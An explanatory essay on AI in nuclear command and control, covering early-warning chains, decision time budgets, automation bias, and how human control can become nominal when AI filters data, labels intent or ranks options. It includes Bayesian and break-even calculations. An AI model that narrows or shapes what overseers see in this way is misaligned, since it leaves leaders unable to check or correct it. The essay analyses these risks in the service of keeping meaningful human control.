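# Automation Bias and Nominal Human Control over Nuclear Weapons

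## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where does AI come in?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn a state's leader of an attack, inform the leader's decision and carry orders to the missiles, submarines and bombers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has some version of NC3. Public sources describe the American version in the most detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

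This replacement is happening as artificial intelligence spreads through the armed forces. Several nuclear-armed governments have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that leaves open what happens before the decision. A president learns of an attack through a chain of sensors, software and officers. If AI does much of the sorting and judging in that chain, the president may hold full authority and still lack the information, time or independence to reach a conclusion different from the AI's. This is called nominal human control. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. The degree of danger depends on who looks at the data, in what order, how many minutes they have, and which of those steps use AI.

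### From a missile's plume to a launch order

Suppose Russia fires a land-based missile at the United States. Its engines burn for four to seven minutes (the boost phase), and their exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors in orbit to detect. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, published a timeline of such an attack in which an American satellite detects the exhaust about one minute after launch. The satellites that now do this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011.

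Radar detects a missile after satellites do. In a North Korean launch, satellites would detect the plume within a minute and two radar sites in Alaska would follow within a few minutes, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the American alert posture, in the NZ Herald. Radar can take longer to detect a missile from deep inside Russia, because the beam does not reach over the horizon. The United States built a radar network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, around 1960. It gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, so half the flight was over before the warning came.

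The reason for waiting is a practice called dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the echo of its own signal from a solid object. A glint of sunlight or a faulty chip that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same moment. The practice helps only if the sensors' errors are independent, and it takes time because confirmation has to wait for the slower sensor.

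A system for warning and attack assessment then collates the reports from satellites, radars and the sensors that register nuclear explosions, and officers on duty judge whether an attack on North America, or on American forces or allies, is under way. They usually conclude that there is no attack. Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents every month, according to a 2024 report by the defence technology site C4ISRNET. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the arrangement as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking and human operators interpreting the data.

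When the officers think the threat may be real, they report it up the chain of command. According to the National Park Service's history of the Minuteman missile, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning headquarters, informs the president. The Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority says the president then holds an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. A surprise attack would probably not leave enough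 time for that, so the planners who wrote the book have already decided most of the president's options.

The president gives the order by reading out identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit", and the Pentagon and Strategic Command then receive and carry out the order. In the old Minuteman II system, the underground crew heard an alarm and a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message and unlocked a small red safe. The whole launch sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The codes and the crew's verification establish that the order is genuine, but no step after the conference includes another check of whether the warning was right.

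The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, with or without a prior attack, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, a president who gives the order and then discovers that the alarm was false cannot cancel it.

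### The minutes, and why they are so few

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile would take about 30 minutes to fly from Russian territory to the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to the coast would take about half that. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), which opposes the current alert posture, estimates 10 to 15 minutes for the submarine missile. These flight times, combined with the figures for detection and launch, give a rough time budget.

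| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Satellite detects the plume | about 1 minute after launch | about 1 minute after launch |
| Crew's launch sequence (Minuteman II figure) | up to 5 minutes | up to 5 minutes |
| Left for radar, assessment, conference and decision | about 24 minutes | about 4 to 9 minutes |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, and it overstates the time the president gets. If radar confirms a land-based missile fifteen minutes before impact and the launch takes five, ten minutes remain for the officers' assessment, the conference and the decision together. That fits an estimate, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts, that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*,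 a critical account of the procedure, adds that the briefing may last less than a minute. With a submarine-launched missile, the entire chain has to fit into those four to nine minutes, at least if the target is Washington or another command centre near the coast. The missile would take somewhat longer to reach silos far inland.

This time pressure comes from one option, launch on warning, which means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. (The American version is called "launch under attack".) Land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, so an attacker could destroy them, and a president who wants to use them may have to do so before the attack arrives. In 1959, the White House adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that once sensors could detect a Soviet launch, the United States would have time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed.

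People have argued about launch on warning ever since. According to the National Security Archive's (2019) documentary history, the physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. The Minuteman force stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended. Critics now say that the United States has no need to hurry, because most of its deployed warheads are on submarines that an attacker cannot find and that would survive to retaliate. Defenders answer that the president is free to wait, that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence, and that no president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out surprise attack.

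AI could weaken both positions. The defenders rely on people to doubt a warning that looks odd, which is harder when software has already presented ambiguous data as a confident assessment. The critics rely on submarines staying hidden, but AI might make them easier to find. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists AI that could reliably locate submerged submarines among the most destabilising possibilities, because a state that no longer trusted its submarines to survive would have more reason to launch early. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

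Other nuclear states face different time pressures. Russia also keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, but its leaders would have less time to decide. Postol (2022), in an analysis of shortfalls in Russia's early-warning system, estimates that they would have only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine-launched attack, and a quarter to a third of the warning time that American leaders have. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its own between submarines and aircraft, so neither has silo-based missiles that it would need to launch before an attack destroyed them. China long kept its weapons off alert, though the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that its military had begun to argue for alert forces and an early-warning system. India and Pakistan share a border, and missiles between them would take only minutes to arrive. Shanahan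 adds that in some of these states the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred than in the United States, which makes it harder to say what counts as AI in nuclear command.

### Where AI enters the chain

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The evidence differs so much between them that it is more useful to consider each function separately than to discuss "AI in nuclear weapons" as a whole.

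Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and distribution of information about military forces, possible targets and world events. It includes early warning (the satellites, radars and analysts that detect and assess a possible missile attack) and the most concrete American example of AI. As infrared sensors become more sensitive, they register more things that are not missiles, and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed machine-learning software to reduce these false tracks. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. These are mostly raw sensor tracks that an analyst dismisses, rather than false warnings of an attack. The software compares a track's speed, shape and altitude with profiles of known missiles and marks the tracks that do not fit. John Stengel, a company executive, told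 C4ISRNET that it then presents the doubtful track to the operator, who makes the decision.

An 80% reduction would leave about 240 false tracks for each real launch, so the operators would still have plenty to do. It is unclear whether they have the software yet, because only its development is documented. Reim reported that it would start operational use in the satellites' ground stations in 2025. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes it as something Northrop was developing in 2024 that could help "if successful".

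Software of this kind is a decision support system, which analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. The operator is a human in the loop, meaning that the action cannot proceed without a human's decision. If the operator cannot follow or check how the software reached its conclusion from the sensor data, the system is opaque to that operator. Automation bias can then produce two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, for instance by sending a warning up the chain of command because the software has labelled a glint of sunlight as a missile. In an omission error, the operator misses a real missile because the software did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. For example, an officer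 who has seen too many bad alerts might ignore a correct one.

AI could also merge data from many sensors instead of filtering data from one. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was soliciting bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the engine should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, within five seconds of receiving the data and preferably within two. The alerts are meant for analysts in the loop, humans "on the loop" (who supervise and can intervene, but don't have to approve the system's actions) and fully automated workflows. The request covers space and missile threats in general, but Agahi discusses the proposed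 system as a possible aid to nuclear warning.

If it did become one, it would add speed but create a problem for dual phenomenology. An officer who receives separate infrared and radar reports can see whether they agree, but can't do so from a single score of, say, 94% unless the designers also show the two sources separately. A model that combines both feeds with intelligence reports about a tense week might also let one source influence how it interprets another. The solicitation doesn't make these problems inevitable, but designers could easily introduce them when the specification stresses finding hidden patterns across sources.

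Agahi also describes more modest proposals. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. The second seems especially attractive because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Unlike most of the other proposals, which add reasons to believe a warning, it would add a reason to doubt one.

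Before any launch decision, AI already forecasts what other states will do. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the contracts of Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force award for an AI platform for strategic decision-making and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine worries about "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. A forecast that a launch is coming could prompt such a strike. Rhombus's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which some 25,000 (78%) proved accurate. That figure means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, and it doesn't give the error rate for predicting an imminent launch, the rare event that matters here. The company says it once helped calm a flare-up between India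 and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation, was something else. AI forecasts could plausibly either prompt a strike or calm a crisis. The contracts show that the military is buying AI forecasts, but not that anyone has connected those forecasts to nuclear command.

Planning is the development and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons, including the ones in the satchel. The public record on AI in planning consists mostly of ideas. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, discussed several in ChinaTalk's recorded conversation *Nukes and AI*. AI might advise that some targets matter less to the president's political objective. It might also make conventional weapons quick enough to destroy a mobile missile launcher, so planners would no longer have to reserve a nuclear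 weapon for it. Vaddi also calls the details of how states build AI into their militaries a well-kept secret, so the absence of public examples is weak evidence that none exist. Planning deserves more attention than it tends to get in this debate, because it produces the short list from which a president with a few minutes must choose. Its importance is easy to miss because it happens in peacetime, without time pressure, and so looks like a safe place for AI.

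In nuclear doctrine, decision-making means the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order. Vaddi suggests that an advanced model could combine intelligence faster than people do, and perhaps more accurately, which would give the president a few more minutes. During a nuclear war, it could also track which targets other strikes had already destroyed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official in the same conversation, rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" as "profoundly wrong". In McGuire's view, AI has to be throughout the system because it will greatly improve warning and detection, and only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. This separation is harder to maintain in practice than on paper, because a president with less than ten minutes to decide has little information beyond what the warning and detection systems have supplied.

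Force direction means carrying out the decision, which can involve launching weapons or stopping, disabling or destroying them. Vaddi says that no American nuclear delivery system has autonomous capabilities that would let it choose when or what to strike, but speculates that in thirty years it might look attractive for a president to approve one overall option and leave autonomous systems already in the region to find and strike their targets. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now. The remaining function, force management, covers the assignment, training, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for similar behind-the-scenes work, such as warhead design and weapon safety. Errors in this work would matter, but they would rarely reach a president as advice.

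### How far it has gone

Official statements describe AI's role more broadly than this record does. In March 2026 Strategic Command stated that AI is now "integral" to its mission. In August its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, mentioned AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation and the replacement of the missiles, submarines and bombers, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported. Neither statement ties AI to a particular step in a launch decision. Strategic Command also has conventional strike missions and a great deal of ordinary intelligence and staff work, so AI could be "integral" to its mission without playing any part in the emergency conference. In a speech the same month, summarised in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll warned that AI may let opponents speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving commanders less time to decide.

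Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave War on the Rocks a more measured assessment in 2026. They said nuclear operations are one of many concerns for the Pentagon and are, for now, "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They named one nuclear area where work continues, the cybersecurity of NC3. This is probably the best summary of priorities on the public record, though the department could give nuclear operations low priority overall and still have a few consequential projects in that area.

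Scharre and Depp's main example of AI in actual operations is the 2026 war with Iran, where it supported intelligence analysis and planning. Agahi reports that the American military also used it to identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. None of this involved nuclear command, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The New Republic argues that the same technology will soon be used in the nuclear arsenal. That claim goes further than the evidence, but the tools could affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. In a war between nuclear powers, an AI-assisted intelligence report that the other side was dispersing its mobile missiles would reach the same small group of officials who might have to judge a launch warning an hour later.

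Shanahan calls these indirect pathways and considers them more insidious than a machine with launch authority, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. In the short run, he worries most about generative AI (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). American agencies are trying it out for general purposes, and its output could end up unattributed in assessments that inform nuclear planning. He wants officials to disclose any such use. In September 2025 he also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Nothing public contradicts him on decision procedures, but the claim about systems looks too strong unless he means "directly" narrowly. The Congressional Research Service lists the infrared satellites as part of NC3, and Northrop was writing machine-learning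 software for them in 2024.

### Automatic launch is something else

In all of these uses, documented or proposed, a human still gives the first order to use nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) define automated nuclear use as a computer system that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. A state might want such a system to make its threats more credible, regardless of how accurate the system is. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied the threat that Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. Automation strengthened the threats further in all three studies, although not consistently on the same measures. A threat is easier to believe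 when the person making it can no longer back down, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window.

The Soviet Union came close to such a machine with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which it developed during the Cold War. Once someone switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. It treated a dead link as a sign that the leaders were dead, and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter waited for a detonation rather than launching on warning, and it was only semi-automatic because the official still had to act. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances, but to military commanders and without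 a machine to determine when the delegation took effect. The Soviet official was a human in the loop by any formal definition, but with the link to Moscow dead, he would have had little besides the machine's own readings to tell him whether a war had really begun.

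## How can a human make the decision without controlling it?

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, puts a head of state in much the same position as the Soviet official in Perimeter's bunker. Lin, who studies security and emerging technology at Stanford, imagines a command chain with no people in it until the end. AI processes satellite and radar data, interprets it, and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader then decides. This satisfies the usual promise to keep a human in the loop, because nothing launches until the leader acts. But the leader has only the information the AI supplied, so can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

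As far as the public record shows, nobody has built a chain without people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that simpler forms of AI already operate in areas such as early-warning sensors, but these uses are far more limited than such a chain.

The case matters because a chain of officers can produce nearly the same result. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether American policy would let an officer simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or whether someone must first understand the data and form a judgement. If ten officers pass on a confidence score that none of them can check, the president is no better informed than the leader in Lin's version.

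### How the leader loses control

Someone or something has to discard most of the evidence before it reaches the leader, because no president could look through all the false tracks that infrared satellites register. Once software does this, the leader won't see what it removed, which may include reasons for doubt. If a radar detects nothing, for example, and the software discards that result because it rates the radar as unreliable, nobody in the emergency conference will know about the conflicting reading. Shanahan warns that AI spread across nuclear command could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

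Labels can have the same effect. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm trained to detect signs that a missile is being fuelled. It could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and might prompt an analyst to look for more information. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intent, which may be wrong if the other side is holding an exercise.

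The leader also chooses from options that have already been narrowed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that automated systems could narrow a decision-maker's options and make escalation harder to manage. Human planners already do this narrowing, as the president's book of war plans shows, but AI could make it harder to spot. Software might generate forty responses to a warning, rank them by how many enemy missiles each would destroy, and show the leader the top three. Waiting to see whether anything lands would destroy no missiles, so it would rank last and not be shown. The leader could choose freely among the three, but whoever picked the ranking criterion would already have made the more important choice. This example helps explain why Lin considers AI better suited to tasks with a measurable right answer than to recommending courses of action.

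With enough time, a leader could ask for the missing radar report or the other thirty-seven options, but a missile attack leaves only minutes. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that comes with the task, as in missile warning, from time pressure that commanders create. Their example of the second is Israel's reported use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza. They cite a press investigation in which an anonymous source said human reviewers were often no more than a "rubber stamp" and spoke of spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was male. Those reviewers had the authority to reject any target. Nuclear warnings are too rare to create the production-line pressure that the source described, but a missile's flight time could leave officers just as little time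 to think.

A military can also lose human control through staffing decisions made years before a crisis. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, raises this risk in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). A military that trusted its warning software completely might cut the number of watch officers or take them out of the loop. It would then have nobody to do what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction. The officers who stay may also get worse at the job, since Horowitz and colleagues point out that people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to take over from it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, adds that they can lose critical judgement too.

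Finally, people may have the evidence, time and skill to disagree with the machine and still find it safer to go along. As Amoroso and colleagues describe, an operator who overrides the system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. This incentive applies more clearly to officers and advisers than to the leader, since having someone else to blame would matter little to a president who had started a nuclear war by mistake. But a duty officer who dismisses a high-confidence warning risks being blamed for missing an attack, and the president depends on what that officer reports.

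### What real control needs

Governments lack a shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control", according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025). Lin prefers "meaningful human control" even without a firm definition, because the phrase makes people ask what the human is there to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adds "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition for control, on the grounds that a person who hasn't been able to think a decision through doesn't control it.

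One practical test of control is whether the human would have a realistic chance of discovering that the AI was wrong and acting on it. This requires four things, and control is nominal if any one of them is missing.

- Independent information: at least some evidence must reach the human without passing through the AI, such as a radar crew's own report of what is on its screen.
- Time: the minutes that count are those left after the information arrives.
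- Competence: somebody has to know what a faulty warning looks like. That person will rarely be the president, so control at the top depends on the skill of people further down.
- Freedom to refuse: officers need to be able to report doubt without ruining their careers, and the leader needs an option other than launching.

A leader could believe a warning of attack completely and still refuse to kill millions of people in return. Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in nuclear decisions, and that people without a real fear of nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make them. An AI that made the warning more accurate would not affect the leader's choice unless it also removed the option of waiting.

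But more human involvement is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighters launched by catapult from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep both hands off the stick during launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than a person can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. This is right about carrier launches, but there the Navy has good evidence that pilots should leave the computer alone, because launches are routine and everyone can see at once whether the aircraft is flying. Nobody has comparable evidence about software that detects nuclear attacks.

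### How much should one alarm count?

Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that something is true after new evidence arrives, can be used to work out how much difference independent information makes to a leader. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once a day, and the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. If there is an attack, the system raises an alarm 99% of the time. If there isn't, it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, although many people would expect nearly all of them to be, because the system sounds very reliable.

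Over 10 million days, attacks occur on 100 days, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 days. Of the roughly 1,099 alarms, then, about 9% are real. An alarm is still very informative, since it raises the chance of an attack from 0.001% to 9%. But attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

The same calculation takes one line with odds:

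odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. Odds of about 1 to 100,000 become odds of about 1 to 10.

Suppose a second sensor, with the same error rates, also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the leader can multiply the odds of attack by 9,900 again. The second sensor confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms but repeats only 0.1 of the 1,000 false ones on average, which raises the chance of attack to about 99.9%. Dual phenomenology rests on this arithmetic, which explains why early-warning officers are willing to spend scarce minutes waiting for the radar.

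This result depends on the two channels being independent. Suppose the second channel repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both pass through the same software. It then confirms 98 real attacks and about 100 false ones, so two alarms mean only a 50% chance of attack. If the second channel repeats everything the first one reports, it adds no information, and the chance stays at 9%. In all three cases, the leader would hear that two systems have detected an attack.

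| What the leader hears | Prior 1 in 100,000 | Prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Two alarms, second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, second only repeats the first | 9% | 99% |

Lin describes a real case in which warning channels failed together. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so every channel indicates an attack. Lin thinks an AI integrating those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone had to look outside the data to discover the mistake. Two AI models could have a similar weakness if they were trained on the same simulated attacks, even if one read infrared images and the other read radar.

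The right-hand column shows the effect of a crisis. If intelligence reports put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm, a single alarm raises it to 99%. The sensor is as reliable as before, but an alarm that would probably be false on a quiet day now looks almost certain to be real. It is rational for a leader to take the crisis into account, because an attack really is more likely in one. The danger is that the conclusion now depends mostly on the estimate of 1 in 100, which may be wrong.

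American procedures have relied on something like this assumption that an attack is more likely in a crisis. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair on how NORAD assessed warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Intelligence from a tense month and a false alarm from one faulty sensor could therefore produce a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

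If an AI supplies the prior as well as reading the sensors, the leader may be unable to notice either kind of error. Suppose the true prior is 1 in 100,000, but the AI has misread an exercise as preparation for war and puts it at 1 in 100. It will report a 99% chance of attack when the right answer is 9%. The leader can't tell from that figure whether it came mostly from the sensors or from the political forecast. The AI might also count the same evidence twice. If an intelligence summary already mentions the satellite alarm, and the AI raises its prior because of that summary, it will multiply the odds by 9,900 twice for a single alarm. Starting from 1 in 100,000, one broken sensor would then lead it to report 99.9%, the same figure it would report if two independent sensors agreed.

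No one knows the right prior, either. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of how the American command system should interpret imperfect sensors, warns that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence exists to estimate them. With a prior of 1 in a million, one alarm would mean a 1% chance of attack, and with a prior of 1 in 10,000 it would mean 50%. It is hard to see how anyone could establish which of these priors is closer to the truth on a given day, so a system that reported "9%" would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

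### The break-even rule

So far the example has been about one alarm. To compare warning systems over many years, a simple rule is more useful:

mistaken launches = false alarms that reach the leader × chance that the leader accepts one

"Accepts" here means that the leader orders a launch. AI can reduce the number of false alarms that reach the leader but raise the share the leader accepts, so better software can make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one false alarm reaches the leader each decade and that the leader would accept 1% of such alarms. After the state installs AI, false alarms fall by 80%, but the leader has come to trust the system and would accept 10%.

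| | False alarms per decade | Chance of acceptance | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| With AI, acceptance rises tenfold | 0.2 | 10% | 1 in 500 years |
| With AI, acceptance rises fivefold | 0.2 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| With AI, acceptance doubles | 0.2 | 2% | 1 in 2,500 years |

The risk doubles in the second row, even though the system gives a fifth as many false alarms. The third row is the break-even point. Reducing false alarms lowers the risk only if acceptance rises by a smaller factor.

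Even if a tenfold rise is too high, there are two reasons to expect some increase. First, if AI cuts the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, the chance that a single alarm signals a real attack rises from 9% to 33%, so even a leader with no automation bias should take it more seriously. Second, trust can grow faster than accuracy. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, Horowitz gives the example of people who treat an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 85, 90 or 95% of the time. An algorithm that is right nine times out of ten is much harder to challenge than one that is no better than a coin flip, which people soon see through. The size of this effect in nuclear decisions is unknown, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a military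 sample than in the general public, which is somewhat reassuring.

The rule is a simplified version of a model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), the main paper by Barrett and colleagues. The model follows a false alarm through the American system of the Cold War. A sign of attack from one kind of sensor led to a "missile display conference". If a second kind confirmed it, officers held a "threat assessment conference", and only a high-confidence assessment led to the "missile attack conference" that brought in the president. Each year between 1977 and 1983, there were 43 to 255 missile display conferences, no more than two threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conferences. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that each one passes every stage and ends in a launch.

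Those figures also show that officers already stop nearly all false alarms, which is why the rule counts only the ones that reach the leader. Software such as Northrop's might mostly remove sensor tracks that an analyst would have dismissed anyway, and leave the rare convincing ones.

When Barrett and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate in their model, the risk of war fell less than proportionally. They had estimated how likely officers are to pass a false alarm up the chain of command from the number of alarms that officers had stopped before. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers would stop the next one, so the estimated chance of failure rises. This effect is statistical rather than psychological, so it does not support the break-even rule. Officers who have rarely seen a false alarm may also be worse at recognising one, because they have had little practice,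 but the model does not test this.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, use similar reasoning to argue that promises of human control offer an "illusion of safety" unless someone measures the result. They suggest drawing a tree of events with a probability for each step: an AI reports a threat that does not exist, the backup systems fail to correct it, the operators fail to check the source data, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the error gets past every safeguard. As with the two sensors, the multiplication works only if each probability accounts for the earlier failures. Operators who catch 99% of errors in general may catch far fewer of those convincing enough to fool the backup systems. Saltini and Pan mention a ceiling of 1 accidental launch in 10 million years as one possible goal. The best row in the table above, at 1 in 2,500 years,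 is 4,000 times that rate.

### When AI would lower the risk

Many people who warn about automation bias also think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Depp and Scharre write that, if states implement it properly, AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Horowitz and colleagues expect many uses of automation to increase reliability, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. In the interview, Horowitz also asks what was doing the job before and how well, a question critics tend to skip. Tired people staring at screens also make mistakes. They have never seen a real nuclear attack either, so they learn from the same kind of simulated data as the algorithm would.

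This is a good objection to any argument that compares an imperfect AI with an ideal officer. The break-even rule avoids this problem because it compares two whole systems, including the false alarms and the leader's reactions in each. The rule supports the optimists' view in several situations.

In the simplest case, acceptance stays roughly where it was. Horowitz thinks this could happen with experience. The 2026 article describes how new technologies often go through a period of overconfidence, then a "trust gap" in which people rely on them too little, and eventually reach calibrated trust, which matches the system's real accuracy. A small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. Horowitz also expects militaries to be careful, because they want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control. The weak point is that people calibrate their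 trust by seeing when a system is right and when it is wrong, but early-warning officers see plenty of false alarms and no real attacks.

The rule also favours AI when acceptance was already high. If a leader would already accept half of all false alarms, acceptance can at most double, to 100%, so a fivefold cut in false alarms must reduce the risk. Leaders may well be this accepting in a severe crisis. Barrett and colleagues found no historical case from which to estimate how often leaders would launch on a false warning in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, for an average of 50%. About half of the total risk in their model came from such crises, even though they assumed one would most likely occur every 50 years and last two to four weeks. If AI cut false alarms during those weeks, it would greatly reduce the total risk. But an AI that supplied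 its own crisis prior could turn a single faulty sensor into a 99% warning during those same weeks, so more false alarms might reach the leader.

Then there is time. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch faster, it could "buy back time" for the leader to think. The model by Barrett and colleagues gives a way to estimate what a few minutes are worth. They assume that the time officers need to resolve a low-level false alarm varies randomly around an average, most likely 3.5 minutes. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is then

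e^(−time available ÷ average time needed)

With seven minutes available, about 14% of false alarms would still be unresolved, compared with about 6% with ten minutes. The three extra minutes would more than halve the number of unresolved false alarms a leader has to face.

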